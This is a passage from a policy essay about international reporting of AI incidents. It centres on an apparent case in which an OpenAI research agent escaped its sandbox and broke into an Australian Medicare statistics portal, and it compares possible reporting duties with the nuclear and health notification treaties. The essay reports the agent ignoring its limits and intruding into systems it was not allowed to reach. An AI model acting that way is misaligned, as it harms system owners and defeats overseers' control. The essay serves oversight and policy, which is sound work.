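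The bill's reach also depends on companies wanting Australian business. Canberra has leverage over OpenAI, which has staff and lobbyists there, but very little over a developer with no Australian customers whose agent gets onto an Australian server. PM&C seems aware of this, since it recommends encouraging AI companies to set up research and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage".

Australia's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, told an online event that AI companies calling for more regulation may not know how far existing rules, including cybersecurity rules, already cover them. She has a point about security standards, but the incident-reporting rules in Australia's main cyber law did not cover the Medicare portal.

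### OpenAI's promises

In its apology, OpenAI promised dedicated support for the affected agencies, money for Australian cyber defences from a US$1 billion global fund, and an Australian task force to recommend improvements, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). Kwon told the committee that the company now reports data security incidents immediately.

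OpenAI says it has blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and now gives agents stored copies of web pages. This technical change is probably the most useful one, because an agent that can read only a stored copy of a statistics portal cannot break into the real one. The company also says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and paged staff to review it urgently.

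The Australian government has no independent way to check any of this. It could find out whether the promise of immediate reporting was kept only if it learned of an incident from someone else, and the Medicare case shows how unlikely that is. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting, so the government has little reason to rely on a voluntary promise.

### Who should warn the other country

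The developer can give the fastest warning because it has the logs. Information Age reported that by early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A foreign ministry would have needed OpenAI's records to write those notices. But a developer may not know whom to contact in a country where it has no staff.

The developer's government already knows its counterparts, and they will answer its calls. But it can pass on only what the developer tells it.

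International law offers some support for a government's duty to warn. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and dozens of sailors died. The International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The same principle could require a government to give warning if it knows an agent on its territory is attacking foreign servers, but not if it is unaware of the attack. No court has extended the principle that far.

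The developer and its government should therefore both give notice, and neither should wait for the other. The developer would alert the system's operator and the affected country's national cyber centre at the same time as it reported to its own government. Its report would list the foreign victims, and its government's reporting desk would confirm with each country, within a day, that the right people had received the warning. If legislators can agree on only one of these duties, it should be the developer's.

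Some servers are in one country and belong to an organisation in another. For example, an Australian hospital might keep its records on a server in a Singapore data centre. If an escaped agent gets into that server, the agent's developer should send a report to the hospital and the Australian government first, because they can judge what the agent reached, and send a copy to Singapore's government.

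### Secrecy on both sides

If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach to the NSA in August and the agency had classified the report, Australia would probably still have got a warning quickly, since it is one of America's closest intelligence partners. Kenya or Indonesia might have waited much longer.

An intelligence agency also has a conflict of interest, because it could use a report of an unpatched hole in a foreign government's server to spy on that government instead of warning it. This is another reason to have a civilian agency receive the reports.

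Information that a developer reports in confidence in the United States can still become public in another country, because American confidentiality rules do not bind bodies such as the Australian parliament. In November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach after a senator asked for them, and Information Age writes that ABC News obtained OpenAI's original notice. In some of the messages, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. These disclosures served the public, but they may lead other developers' lawyers to cut future notices to a few lines.

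Intelligence agencies partly solve this problem by writing a report in two parts, with the material that anyone may see below a "tear line". The shareable part of an AI report would give the affected system, the dates, the security hole and the steps to take now. The sender would never classify that part, and would write it assuming that a parliament might publish it once the hole was closed. The account of how the agent got out of its sandbox would stay above the line. OpenAI's notice to Services Australia contained roughly what belongs below the line, so splitting the report would not have delayed the warning.

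### The channels that exist

Governments already have at least three ways to tell one another about such events.

**National cyber response teams** come closest to being able to handle an urgent warning. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre work together routinely and have staff on duty at night. Teams around the world use the colour labels of the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely a recipient may share information. They can send the address of a vulnerable server, the time of an intrusion and instructions for a repair. But they have no standard way to describe why a model ignored its limits, and a false police tip would fall outside their work. Sharing between national teams is also mostly voluntary. The UN opened a directory of government cyber contacts in 2024, which helps countries without established working relationships but does not oblige anyone to use it.

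Ten members, including Australia, the EU, the UK and the US, launched the **international network of AI safety and security institutes** in 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes run joint tests and compare methods. They could tell one another that an agent broke into a portal after having trouble finding figures on skin medicines, and each could then test other models for the same behaviour. But the network has no emergency desk and cannot demand a company's logs. Australia's institute heard about the Medicare breach nine days after the email arrived.

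The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, works to make incident records comparable. Its 2025 framework for reporting AI incidents has 29 criteria, such as the type of harm and the system involved, and seven of them are mandatory. Its public monitor collects incidents from the news. Both can help researchers find patterns across countries, but because the monitor relies on the press, it could not have listed the Medicare breach before Albanese announced it.

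The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarizes a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, recommends shared international incident repositories. It also urges governments to help write the common definitions instead of inheriting them. The experts disagreed about whether a definition should require proven damage or also include near-misses and hazards. If Australia counts near-misses and the United States doesn't, a shared repository will make Australia look more dangerous.

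### Two treaties on early warning

None of these channels obliges a government to warn another. Two older agreements do, for nuclear accidents and for disease.

| | Early Notification Convention (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005 revision) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | An accident with an actual or likely release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's radiological safety | An event that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern |
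| Who gives notice | The country whose facilities or activities, or those of its companies, are involved | The country where the event occurs |
| Recipient | Countries that are or may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the IAEA itself | The World Health Organization (WHO) |
| Time allowed | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the country assesses the event, with 48 hours for the assessment |
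| Fine for silence | None | None |

Countries wrote the nuclear convention within months of the explosion at Chernobyl. The Soviet Union had acknowledged the explosion only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Few accidents have tested the convention since. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, Japan kept the IAEA informed, but South Korea complained that Japan had released contaminated water into the sea without warning it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its nuclear complex there was the source, and no country has reported an accident that would explain the release. Because the levels in Europe were harmless, a lawyer could argue that the convention did not require a report.

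The health rules have been tested many more times, with mixed results. On 31 December 2019 WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health authority's website. It asked China for information the next day. China first replied on 3 January, though the rules call for a first reply within 24 hours. South Africa reported the Omicron variant promptly in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A country that saw this might hesitate before reporting the next variant, much as a developer might after seeing the EU question OpenAI.

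### How far the comparison holds

Both treaties require a warning before anyone is certain of the harm. The same rule would suit AI incidents, since OpenAI waited to be sure.

To decide what to report under the health rules, officials also ask whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. The Medicare breach would probably meet this test. It did no serious damage, but it was unusual, and it probably could have spread internationally because the company's agents were reaching systems in several countries. A similar test for AI incidents would cover unusual events that did little harm, which triggers based on injury miss.

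The deadlines would also have helped. Suppose OpenAI had told the US government on 12 August, a day after discovering the breach, and the US government had then taken the full 48 hours to assess it and 24 more to notify Australia. The Australian government would have known by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. A direct notice from OpenAI on 12 August would have reached it three days earlier still.

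The nuclear convention is the better model for deciding who should receive a report. WHO generally does not pass a country's report on to all the others until it has confirmed the event or declared an emergency, but Australia needed to be told directly.

The comparison also fails because intrusions are harder to detect. Other countries can detect fallout and disease themselves, so a government that stays silent will often get caught. An intrusion may leave traces only on a single server that nobody is watching, and other governments would rarely know that a warning was missing.

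The treaties also bind states, which license nuclear plants and run health services. The US government does not license AI developers, and no company has to file incident reports with it. It would have to require those reports before a treaty could make it pass them on.

The countries affected by an escaped agent are also harder to predict than those affected by a nuclear accident. Norway can work out in advance which nuclear plants are upwind, but an agent can reach a server anywhere, so a government can tell which countries to notify only from the logs. Accidents that spread radiation across borders are rare, while OpenAI alone has already had to notify more than 100 organisations. An AI agreement would therefore need a threshold, with urgent notice of unfixed security holes, stolen data and agents that are still active, and periodic lists of other incidents.

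An agreement on AI incidents could work with fewer countries than one on disease outbreaks, which can start anywhere, because only a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, have companies that train the most capable models. An agreement between the United States and its allies would have covered all the known cases of 2026. Including China would be harder because each side would suspect the other of disguising an attack as an accident, but that suspicion is also a reason to set up a hotline.

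CISA in the United States and the Australian Cyber Security Centre could agree on a one-page notice for incidents involving AI agents without waiting for a treaty or the 2027 bill. To rehearse, CISA would send a mock notice at 2.42am Canberra time, and the two agencies would count the hours until someone who could act on it had read it.
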